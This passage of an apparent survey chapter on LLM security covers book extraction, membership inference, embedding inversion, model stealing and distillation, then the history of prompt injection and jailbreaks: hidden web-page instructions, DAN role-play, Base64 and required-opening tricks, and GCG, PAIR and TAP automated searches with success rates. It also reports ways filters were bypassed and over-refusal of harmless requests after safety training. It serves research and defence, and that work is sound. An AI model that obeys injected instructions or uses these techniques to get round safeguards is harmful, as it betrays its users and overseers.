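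Ahmed and colleagues scored the results by the share of the book that the model reproduced,

recall = m / |B|

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number of matching words in near-exact passages. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. The table shows their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
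|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank their safety. GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused at the end of the first chapter, though the same request could fail and then succeed after a delay.

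How much text can be extracted also depends on the book. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that an open model was already known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it.

All four models are now old, but newer models have the same problem. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test built from real software bugs, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes almost word for word.

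A second 2026 study reported a more striking result, which led to a dispute over how to measure memorisation. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. By the study's measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, even when fine-tuned only on novels by another author, Haruki Murakami.

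Cooper (2026) rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who also worked on the competing book study, points out that the measure counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Five words can match by chance. The summaries also supply names, events and distinctive words in the right order, so a capable model could rebuild a short phrase without having memorized it. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories as a control, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result they described as almost no extraction.

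Liu and colleagues now break the coverage down by length of match, which supports much of Cooper's criticism. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the covered words came from matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% from matches of 50 or more. They also added controls for chance matches with unrelated books. These controls don't replace the test Cooper wanted, which was to run the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained.

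Some of the extraction is still real. In GPT-4o's output, matches of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of *Coraline*, and the longest copied passage in the main experiments exceeds 460 words, far more than chance or a summary could explain. Fine-tuning can therefore bring back memorised books, but for most titles the amount is much smaller than the headline result suggests. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that studies should always compare training text with similar text the model has never seen, since a chatbot will repeat either if it is in the prompt.

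### Does membership inference work on LLMs?

Attacks that test whether a record x was in the training set of a model M differ in the score f(x; M) that they compare with a threshold. The simplest score is the average loss. The strongest attacks calibrate the score with reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with x and some without. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) then asks which group the target model resembles more:

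Λ(x) = p(loss on x | x in training) / p(loss on x | x not in training)

Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member as more likely to be in the training data than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Several studies reported that membership inference attacks on LLMs reached an AUC of about 0.8. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) found that such results could come from a flaw in the tests. The members were older than the non-members, so an attack could score well by detecting differences between old and new text. When Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same dataset and tried five attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights, the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except code.

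They attribute this partly to LLM training, in which a model sees each passage about once among billions of tokens and so has little chance to overfit. Membership is also not clear-cut in natural language. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared in it. When the attacker changed a few words of a passage from the training set, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member, even though the altered text might reveal the same private facts.

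These five attacks may have been too weak, because none of them involved training a set of reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights and attacking them with LiRA. The attack clearly beat guessing, but under ordinary training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Training a smaller model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

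The two studies largely agree that LLMs carry a membership signal, but that after one pass over a huge dataset it is weak for most individual records. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a passage and how easily LiRA could identify it as a member, so a good result on one test does little to predict the result on the other.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference attacks work when the attacker combines evidence from many documents. This helps a publisher who wants to know whether a company trained on its archive, but not someone trying to find out whether a single patient's note was in the training data.

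Even a working attack can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. Suppose it catches 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and one record in 1,000 is a member. Among 100,000 records there are 100 members, of which the attack flags 5, and 99,900 non-members, of which it flags 999. A flagged record is therefore a member in only

5 / (5 + 999) ≈ 0.5%

of cases. If half of the attacker's records were members to begin with, the same attack would be right about 83% of the time. This is one reason membership tests work better inside an extraction attack. The model itself generates the candidates, and the attacker keeps only the most extreme ones, so a much larger share of them are real copies.

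### Model inversion and text embeddings

Unlike extraction, model inversion may reconstruct a private input or attribute only approximately. In an early form, an attacker searched for the image x that made a face-recognition model most confident that it showed a given person y:

x* = argmax over x of P(y | x)

The result was a blurry but recognisable face, which need not match any photograph in the training set.

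For text, the main target is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. RAG systems store embeddings to find relevant documents quickly, and some operators treated them as harmless because people can't read them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to guess the text behind an embedding. The model embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess, repeating this several times. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. The attacker must be able to run the same embedding model, and longer passages are harder to recover, but leaked embeddings may well expose the documents they were made from.

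### Copying the model

An attacker may also want the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The attack exploits the shape of that layer. An LLM summarises the text so far in a vector h of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

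z = W · h

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand. The score vectors therefore all lie in a d-dimensional space, however varied the prompts. An attacker who collects more than d of them can work out d with standard linear algebra and then recover W up to an unknown change of coordinates. The researchers also determined GPT-3.5 Turbo's d, which OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that recovering the model's full last layer would cost under $2,000.

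The interface returned only a few token probabilities at a time, but it also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could combine these two features to reconstruct the remaining probabilities. OpenAI and Google restricted the features after learning of the attack. The attack did not recover the deeper layers, which hold most of a model's weights, so it could not produce a working copy of the model.

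Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering its weights. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

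This is less clearly theft than taking the layer was. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the accusation was part of a long argument about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The false accounts are the clearest wrong. The individual questions may look like any customer's, in which case safety training would not lead the model to refuse them.

### Defences and their limits

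Common forms of deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, have done little to prevent extraction, even though repetition is a main cause of memorisation. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, only one of which was trained on deduplicated data. They estimated that an attacker could extract about 6.76 million distinct 50-token sequences from each. Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove text repeated within a page, or passages from a famous book quoted on thousands of different pages.

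Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training method T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differentially private training usually caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise to every update. Its guarantee limits membership inference, because an attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. If δ is negligible and the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it can catch at most 2.7% of members when ε = 1. When ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the attack.

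The noise added in differentially private training lengthens training and makes the model worse at rare material, so OpenAI didn't use the method for GPT-2 or GPT-3. It is also hard to define a "record" on the web. If the privacy guarantee covers single pages, it protects a phone number on one page much better than one that appears on 20.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who plants training data that makes a model memorise a secret the attacker has never seen. The attack recovered a social security number from the smallest GPT-2 even after differentially private training. The theorem behind differential privacy allows such a leak when ε is large or the secret appears in several records. A buyer therefore learns little from the label "differentially private" without knowing the value of ε and the definition of a record.

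Output filters compare a model's answer with protected text and block close matches. Google's filter sometimes returned an empty answer to Ahmed and colleagues, who got around it by changing their settings and requests. They avoided refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet just by asking for shorter pieces. Such a filter also needs a list of what to protect, which is feasible for well-known novels but hardly for every private address that a model may have memorised.

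Unlearning tries to remove chosen material from a finished model, usually by further training, because retraining without the material is very expensive. It is hard to tell whether the material has been removed or only hidden. In Nasr and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT failed more than 90% of the time to complete passages that it had certainly memorised, so an unlearned model could also fail to reproduce a text and still hold it. Liu and colleagues found something similar in the open model Llama 3.1 405B, whose original version could reproduce up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book. Chat tuning suppressed most of the copying, but fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought much of it back. Chat tuning isn't designed to erase anything, but a convincing test of unlearning would have to include this kind of fine-tuning attack.

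Rate limits make extraction slower and more expensive. They would have done little against the attack on ChatGPT, which needed only $200 worth of queries, or the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recovered three-quarters of a novel in 171 requests. Cost is a bigger obstacle to the fine-tuning attack on books. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of that study cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 each, and it produced scattered fragments that a reader would need the original to put in order. Distillation requires far more queries, but an attacker can divide them among many accounts. Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed. To catch such a campaign, a company has to link accounts that look ordinary individually.

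## 2022 and 2023: jailbreaks and prompt injections written by hand

Fooling an image classifier usually required using gradients, and extracting training data required thousands of queries and some statistical analysis. Once developers had trained LLMs to follow instructions, anyone could attack them by writing instructions in plain English. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, and jailbreaks spread soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

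### The first prompt injections

In 2022, programmers built products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main LLM, by writing a fixed instruction and pasting the customer's text after it. A translation service might need only a one-line instruction to translate the text into French. On September 11, Riley Goodside gave GPT-3 a prompt like this, but replaced the text to be translated with an order to skip the translation and write a taunt. GPT-3 wrote the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not obey them.

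A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He also got GPT-3 to reveal the wording of a translation prompt, a worry for companies whose product was largely a prompt. That same week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president unless he supported remote work.

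Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks worked. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and tried to make GPT-3 either print a string of their choice or reveal the prompt. On the newest version they tested, attempts to make it print a hostile sentence succeeded 58.6% of the time, and attempts with a harmless string succeeded 70.0% of the time. The smallest version printed the hostile sentence in only 13.8% of attempts. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's instructions, though the trend across the five versions wasn't smooth.

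Small changes in wording could make an attack much more successful. A plain request to print the prompt worked 2.9% of the time, while a request to spell-check it worked 23.6% of the time. An attacker could find the better wording by trial and error, without any knowledge of machine learning. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, Stanford student Kevin Liu used a similarly simple request to make Microsoft's Bing Chat disclose its instructions.

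### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

In all these cases the attacker typed the injection into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that once a model reads web pages and emails, an attacker can reach it without using the application, and called this indirect prompt injection.

Suppose an assistant can browse the web and send email, and a user asks it to find a hotel in Lisbon. An attacker has published a page about Lisbon hotels, with a comment in its code that browsers don't display. In the comment, the attacker asks any AI model reading the page to email the user's recent messages to an outside address. The assistant's software fetches the page and adds its text, including the comment, to the model's input after the system prompt and the user's request.

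The model computes the probability of each possible next token from all of that text. If the comment makes an email command likely enough, the model generates one, including the recipient and contents. The software confirms that the command is well formed and that the assistant is allowed to send email, then sends the messages. The model then lists some hotels, and the user may notice nothing. The attacker has not broken into a server or contacted the user.

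Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the main parts of this chain separately. They opened web pages stored on their own computer beside Bing Chat, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it followed instructions in the pages' hidden comments. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it complied when a page contained similar text. Microsoft's filters apparently checked the user's messages but not the contents of web pages.

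In one test, Bing Chat received a hidden instruction to find out the user's name without raising suspicion. When a researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather, Bing Chat asked about the journalist's work and whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered a link to an "exclusive" website with a code made from that name. The instruction did not include any of these tactics.

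The researchers built a mock email assistant on GPT-4. After reading a malicious message, it looked up the user's contacts and sent them the same message, so the injection could spread like a computer worm. Another mock assistant saved an injection in its long-term memory and came under the attacker's control again in a later session.

These tests showed what was possible but not how often it would happen, because Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates and the mock assistants saw only prepared content. Injections against GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, were much less effective inside larger programs. However, many of the injections worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes.

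### One stream of tokens, and the comparison with SQL

Injections work because the model receives everything as a single stream of tokens. From the developer's instructions s, the user's question u and a retrieved document d, it computes

P(next token | s, u, d)

This calculation has no rule that makes s override d. Training can only increase the influence of s, and an attacker who writes d can try to outweigh that influence.

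Parameterised queries can prevent the equivalent flaw in databases, SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a gap in it, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as a value. If someone enters a command as a customer's name, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds no match.

Willison hoped in 2022 that LLM providers could offer separate fields for instructions and data. One OpenAI model already had both fields, yet injections in the data field still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his original post saying that this solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture.

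In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a stronger objection, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equivalent fix. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that the risk in an LLM will remain. He therefore advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and to avoid LLMs where they can't accept the remaining risk.

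The comparison with SQL injection accurately describes how developers create the flaw, by joining trusted and untrusted text, but it misleads them about how to fix it. David C also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning, because those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had protected.

Another difference is that a database never needs to execute a customer's name as a command, whereas people often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a software manual. Even a perfect record of where each token came from would not show which of those instructions the user wants followed.

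### Role-play jailbreaks and their patches

People first wrote jailbreaks as a hobby. The best-known early example was DAN, short for "do anything now", in which users asked ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. In some versions, the character lost points for refusing. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

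The collection shows attackers adapting to OpenAI's updates. Shen and colleagues first found DAN in January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums a month later. Later prompts combined the role-play with other techniques, such as a pretend "developer mode" or a false claim that the model's knowledge was out of date. The longest prompts appeared in the months when OpenAI released new versions, although length had no clear effect on success. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family of prompts reached Reddit 142 days after it appeared on Discord.

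Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the prompts on 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. The table gives the share of successful attempts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT.

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
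| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures without a jailbreak are high because the policy covered topics such as legal and financial advice, which the model usually gave anyway. The March version answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average one and 100% with the best one.

Much of the November version's large apparent safety improvement came from recognising known prompts. It refused even to add one and one when the request included a familiar jailbreak, but it answered restricted questions without a jailbreak as often as before. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, and they got around it by rewording the prompts. Putting typing errors in 5% of the words raised the most effective prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and errors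 in 10% raised it to 85.7%. Some obscure prompts from the collection still worked unchanged. Patching against a popular prompt therefore stopped people who copied it, but someone willing to edit the prompt could often get through in fewer than ten attempts.

### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked why so many different tricks worked, and proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

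Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things, including continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker writes a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. For example, a book-club chatbot might be trained never to reveal an ending. A user asks it who the murderer is and tells it to start its answer with a cheerful sentence about how much fun it is to discuss endings. The model writes that sentence because it was trained not to refuse harmless instructions. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in its training text, so the most likely continuation is the murderer's name.

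Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training. Suppose the same user writes the question in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. The chatbot learned to read Base64 from the web, but its developer trained it to refuse spoilers only in ordinary language, so it may understand the question and answer it.

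Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Required opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
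| Base64 question and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective popular role-play prompt on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination for each model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. When the researchers changed the required opening to a plain "Hello!", the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the ban and encouraged apologies and disclaimers, the rate fell from 25% to zero.

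The best evidence for mismatched generalisation is that Base64 attacks worked less well on a weaker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic answer to only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the code. GPT-4 could read it, which made it easier to attack this way. The two causes can also work together. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 9% of the time when they encoded only the question, 6% when they only asked for an encoded answer, and 34% when they did both.

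Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because more data doesn't remove the conflict between objectives and each new ability gives safety training more to cover. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't block a request written in it. Newer models did resist some attacks better. The role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4, down from 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

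Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because neither company had published its training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both explanations, and it tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that models can resist individually.

### Warnings, delimiters and more refusal training

The easiest response to prompt injection was to add a warning to the system prompt. Goodside's warning failed at once, and later versions have had mixed results. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested brief and detailed warnings not to trust text from tools, and found that they helped some models but not others. A warning is another instruction in the same stream as the attacker's text, so the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

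Developers also tried delimiters, marks that show where untrusted text begins and ends. Goodside suggested a fixed format that put the text to be translated in quotation marks. Another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon defeated this with a text that contained its own closing quotation mark and a finished translation, followed by a new instruction. Perez and Ribeiro had found that separators could also help attackers. Putting a row of ten characters before the injected instruction raised its success rate from 43.6% to 58.6%, perhaps because the row looked like the end of the original instructions.

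Software can stop users from entering the real markers that separate parts of a conversation, but it can't stop them from writing something similar. Training a model to respect the markers also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that once software puts a privileged label on the wrong text, the model gives that text more influence. David C still recommends marking untrusted data because it makes attacks harder. However, the delimiter defence that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once the attack could adapt to it.

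Some people suggested asking a second model whether an injection had taken place. Willison reported an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text also included an instruction for the detector to report that nothing had happened, and the detector followed it.

Developers usually responded to jailbreaks with more refusal training. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But the model also refused a harmless request made in the same role-play, and other kinds of attack still worked on all 32 harmful requests. Refusal training did less against prompt injection, because injected instructions can ask for things an assistant should normally do, such as forwarding an email.

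### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to address the common cause of these attacks. They compared existing LLMs to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above user messages and user messages above text from tools.

The training examples had to teach the model when to obey instructions below the system prompt, since a model that ignored them all would be useless. For compatible instructions, the researchers took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it across different levels, and trained the model to satisfy every part. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. When it could not sensibly continue, they trained it to refuse.

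The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. It worked much better than describing the hierarchy in a system prompt. But the trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI later added a level for application developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ those that obey the instructions at level i, counting down from the system. Then

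Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the developer requires French and the user wants at most 50 words, the model writes a short answer in French. If a retrieved web page then contains an instruction to answer in English, no response can satisfy all three, so the model ignores the page's instruction.

The rule alone would let the attacker's advertisement through, because an instruction on a page to link to a certain shop doesn't conflict with the requirement to write in French or in 50 words. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing, but this also makes the model ignore instructions the user would want it to follow.

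Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept looking for prompts that would make it violate the instruction hierarchy. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still succeeded. The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat answers.

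Other models vary widely. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations in 2026 and found that they followed the hierarchy in anywhere from 32.9% to 97.8% of tests. On average, the models prioritised the system prompt over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, but the user over conflicting text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Several models resisted unauthorised actions better than attempts to change what they reported, so an assistant might refuse to forward a user's mail but still give a false summary of it.

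## 2023 and 2024: attacks found by automated search and the first defences

People had to devise the early jailbreaks themselves, and developers could patch each one that became popular. Eight months after ChatGPT's release, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could find jailbreaks automatically. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adapted earlier gradient attacks on image classifiers to text. Other researchers soon developed searches that needed only a model's answers, and these have remained more useful than GCG.

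### Searching for a suffix with gradients

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, 20 tokens long in the main tests. The program looks for the suffix that minimises

loss = −log p(target | request, suffix)

GCG's target is the opening of an answer that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, the murderer in this novel is" for the book-club chatbot that must never reveal an ending. Wei and colleagues had already exploited a model's tendency to continue from such an opening, but they asked the model to begin with it. GCG instead adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to produce the opening without being asked.

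Zou and colleagues chose a target of this length because a complete harmful answer would tie the search to one request and to wording that the model might never produce. A single agreeable word would be too easy a target, because a suffix could make the model say "sure" by asking for a joke instead.

Tokens are discrete, so GCG represents each one as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary, and computes the gradient with respect to that list. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were swapped in. GCG uses these estimates only to shortlist 256 replacements for each position. It then picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model to measure the true loss for each, and keeps the best. After 500 rounds it has tried 256,000 suffixes.

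An older method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically but chose one position at the start of each round and tested swaps only there. This restriction made it much less effective. When the task was to make Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat print an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%.

To get a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix found this way on Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. They then ran the search on several open Vicuna and Guanaco models at once and tried the resulting suffixes on closed models. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests on which the suffixes succeeded.

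| Closed model (2023) | Request alone | With one suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt from PaLM 2 and counted a success if any was harmful, which raised the figures for that model. The strong results on GPT-3.5 may be partly due to the use of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers. As the search continued, transfer to closed models improved and then declined while the loss on the open models was still falling, probably because the suffixes were overfitting to the open models.

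### How GCG's standing has changed

These suffixes turned out to transfer less widely than claimed. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and two others, the suffixes produced no extra harmful answers on average. Suffixes tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work even on the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model. They did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

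Their results also showed that refusing plain requests is weak evidence of robustness. Models whose safety training used comparisons between answers were hard to break, even with suffixes tuned directly on them. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers were much easier to break, although they also refused many plain requests.

Some of GCG's apparent success came from the scoring. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early study of countermeasures, followed Zou and colleagues in counting a reply as a jailbreak if it contained none of 29 stock phrases, such as "I cannot", "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule can count a rambling, useless reply as a success and a harmful reply containing the word "illegal" as a failure. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compared a similar rule with GPT-4o's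 judgements and found that the rule greatly overstated GCG's success.

Newer models resist the standard method much better. In the 2026 tests by Mia and colleagues, GCG failed on all 50 requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to write indirect prompt injections, with tokens on both sides of the attacker's instruction. Injections that had worked on a small Qwen model from Alibaba succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

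Hofer and colleagues also replaced the tokens selected using the gradient with random ones and kept the rest of the method. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts, against 25% for the original. This fits Rando and colleagues' description of such searches as close to random. At least on this task, the attack's success seems to come mostly from measuring many swaps and keeping the best.

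GCG is still useful to an attacker with additional resources. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes a version that uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals while its developer was training it to resist injections. A suffix from one such model succeeded 63.9% of the time on a related defended model, where an ordinary GCG suffix never did. *AmpleGCG* (2024) trains a second model on GCG suffixes so that it can write new ones with little computation, and reached success rates of up to 99%. AI systems have since designed stronger search algorithms. Plain GCG is now mainly a stress test for people who have a model's weights, and it is not reliable enough to use alone.

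### Attacker LLMs

An LLM can also write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PAIR, in which an attacker LLM receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt for the target model. A judge model scores the target's reply. If the prompt failed, the attacker receives the reply and the score, writes down what to improve and tries again. Its instructions suggest tactics that con artists also use, such as appeals to logic or authority.

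Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR three attempts in each of 30 parallel conversations, so at most 90 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 48% of 100 requests against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro, and its successes took about 24 queries on average. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat and none against Claude 2.

In the same tests, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% when they tuned a suffix for each request, but the two teams used different requests and different judges. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with human labels and found that the stock-phrase rule wrongly flagged 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, which tends to inflate success rates. Llama Guard, the Meta guard classifier they chose, wrongly flagged 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so it tends to understate success rates.

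*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which extends PAIR into a broader search. The attacker writes four variations of each prompt, and an evaluator model removes any that have drifted off topic before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, then the program keeps the ten most promising prompts and branches again. The table gives the share of 50 requests on which each method succeeded, with the average number of queries in brackets.

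| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

Branching accounted for most of TAP's gain. Without it, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Removing the off-topic check mainly wasted queries, raising the average number from 22.5 to 55.4. Adding Llama Guard, a classifier that checked every answer, gave little extra protection, and TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4.

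These methods still work, though less well on the strongest models. Mia and colleagues measured success rates of 40% for TAP and 22% for PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B. Hofer and colleagues used TAP to write injections against GPT-5, and only 4.7% of attempts with the general-purpose injections succeeded. But when they ran four separate searches, at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the tasks.

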